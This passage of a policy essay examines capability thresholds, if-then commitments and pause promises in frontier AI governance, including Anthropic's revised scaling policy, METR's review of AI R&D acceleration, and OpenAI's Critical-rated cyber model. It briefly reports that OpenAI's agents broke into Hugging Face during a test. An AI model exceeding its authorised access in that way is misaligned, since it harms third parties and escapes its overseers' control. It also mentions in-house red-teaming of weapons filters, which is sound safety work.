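Few organisations would put up with that. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while misses let harm build up unnoticed. A minister who has closed data centres several times for nothing may ignore the next warning, so false alarms can also make a later miss more likely.

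Planners can reduce the problem by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal might lead to more tests and a staffing review, and a stronger one to restrictions on use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. London's planners can also average the Barrier's closures over several years. AI planners don't have that long, but they can use several kinds of test at once.

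### If-then commitments

Developers mainly use triggers in the form of if-then commitments. A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model's release or further development if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

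Karnofsky's main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious user with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. The developer could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

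People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a commitment. Those who think the capability is close will expect it to require strong safeguards soon, and those who think it is decades away will expect it to require little more than testing until then. By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks with similar commitments.

It is hard to know whether a model has crossed the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run that safely. Developers could substitute a harmless germ in a laboratory, but that is slow and expensive, so they mostly use easier tests, such as written questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Easy tests therefore work well while models are weak and become less useful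 as models approach the tripwire.

Karnofsky also acknowledged that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that those commitments would eventually need regulation to back them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

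Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI. By early 2026, Anthropic was running out of easier ways to test whether a model had reached that level. On 10 February, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it said this was getting harder to establish with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

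Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI notes that the new version did not lower any safeguards already in use. But Anthropic moved some stricter safeguards, including a RAND standard for protecting model weights from very capable attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

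Anthropic explains that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, since a company that pauses alone can slow the most advanced AI only by roughly the length of its lead. But competition was a known problem before 2026. Karnofsky's 2024 paper had suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. Under such a clause, a company would pause by default and need a reason to resume. Anthropic's new policy reverses that default. The company promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has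 clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, and only while it thinks it has a significant lead. Evidence about rivals is usually unclear, and in those cases the company has made no promise to delay.

Karnofsky himself led the rewrite at Anthropic. In his forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he had pushed for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic's staff had repeatedly called the old policy an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. A government whose own plan relied on the promise to pause would have had to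 find a replacement at short notice.

The new policy relies more on public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One such goal, set in February, was to build by January 2027 an internal method that could defeat the company's own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outside testers it pays. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October 2026, according to a 19 October update in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company set the goal and graded the result itself, and meeting it did not require giving up any business.

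### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research soon became a test of the new policy. A company would cross it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also cross it if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic defines twice the normal rate as two years' normal progress in one year. If normal progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 each year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 9 × 9 = 81, not by 18.

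METR spent 11 weeks examining confidential data and interviewing Anthropic's staff. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3, so the estimate can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

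People who had seen much the same evidence disagreed about when Anthropic crossed its early-warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed it. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

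Outsiders can't easily settle the question. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would have helped competitors speed up too, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement.

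In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January and was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company could do both, but delaying training slows the next generation of AI, while pausing releases keeps finished models inside the company, where they can still speed up its research.

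Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't seem to have required it either, because that promise applies only when the company has a clear lead, and Amodei said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic therefore slowed down by choice, nine months after it gave up an earlier promise that might have forced it to. This is some evidence that a company can act responsibly without a binding trigger. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell what would have led it to wait six months instead of at least six weeks, or not to wait at all.

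### OpenAI and the Critical level

In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical after accounting for safeguards. It said it would release only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below. In 2025 it revised the framework to require adequate safeguards for models with critical capabilities during development as well as before release.

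On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level, for cyber-security. It also reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyber-security. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

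The trigger led OpenAI to impose controls while it was still unsure, which is what a planner should want when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the start of the release. Under the later version of OpenAI's framework, a critical rating set a standard for safeguards, and OpenAI judged whether it had met that standard. Someone who remembered the 2023 version might have expected the rating to stop development. The capability level was public and fairly clear, but the decision depended on how well the restrictions would hold, which was much harder for outsiders to check.

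### Automatic triggers or structured review?

Sarma and colleagues advise governments against treating indicators as "trip wires" that trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on unforeseen circumstances. Sarma and colleagues prefer tracking several indicators and reassessing plans as the evidence changes.

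They also want concrete triggers for reassessment, so their advice is less opposed to triggers than it first appears. One trigger would be AI that can complete several-week software projects without help, and another would be AI that does more than half of AI research. At either point, a government would have to review any plan that assumed advanced AI would arrive late, but it could still decide what to do.

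Events in 2026 support much of their caution. METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threshold that Anthropic had defined in detail. Thresholds also differ between developers, so the same capability can lead to strict security at one company and a case-by-case decision at another. Companies keep rewriting their thresholds, sometimes for good reasons, and fixed rules would have locked in early mistakes. In April, Anthropic clarified its research threshold because readers could not tell whether it meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which are very different. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further updates to the thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

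The case for automatic triggers is that reviews are easiest to manipulate when the stakes are highest. Managers about to release a profitable model can always say the evidence is ambiguous and ask for another month of tests. Mengesha argues that companies resist written triggers because they want to stay free to manoeuvre under competitive pressure. Outsiders' best reason to ask for written triggers is that they limit this freedom.

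Advance commitments can also help others to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know where the danger point lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. He proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud companies and governments would file their if-then plans before a crisis. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met. Each organisation would then know more about what the others intended to do, although the uncertainty about AI would remain.

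Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause is weak evidence against automatic triggers in general, because the company could cancel it without anyone else's consent. A law, a contract or a bond would be harder to escape. Structured review did not work perfectly either, since METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its early-warning threshold months before the company said it had.

It seems best to make minor, reversible steps automatic and leave major ones to judgement. A trigger could automatically bring in outside reviewers, stop wider release for 30 days and start work on a safeguard that takes a long time to build. After that, the restrictions could continue unless a named official published reasons for lifting them. A false alarm would delay wider release by a month, and a company that wanted to go ahead would have to make its case in public.

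### Which signal for which policy?

Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each kind of policy to the evidence that matters most for it. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even if few people use it yet. A model that can help design a dangerous germ is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need to test models before release and plan for the earlier plausible dates when such models could arrive. Officials also have to ask whether a capability changes the danger in practice, because an attacker may still lack the materials or skill to use it.

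Employers may take years to use a new AI capability, so policies on jobs can respond to measured effects such as job losses and changes in wages and productivity. The number of office workers who have lost their jobs is a much better guide to how many people need help than an impressive AI demonstration.

Waiting for a set threshold before acting works only if the change is gradual. Suppose a government decides to start building a new income-support scheme when 2 per cent of office jobs have disappeared. The statistics arrive three months late, and the scheme takes two years to build. If jobs disappear at a rate of 1 percentage point a year, about 4 per cent will have gone by the time the scheme opens. If they disappear at 10 points a year, about 25 per cent will have gone.

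Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If AI quickly automates a wide range of office work, retraining may not help much either, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time. They recommend building the system in advance, including the budget for higher unemployment insurance and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, then using economic evidence to decide when to start it. In the fast case of the example, if the scheme already existed and took three months to start, about 7 per cent of office jobs would have gone before help arrived, instead of 25 per cent.
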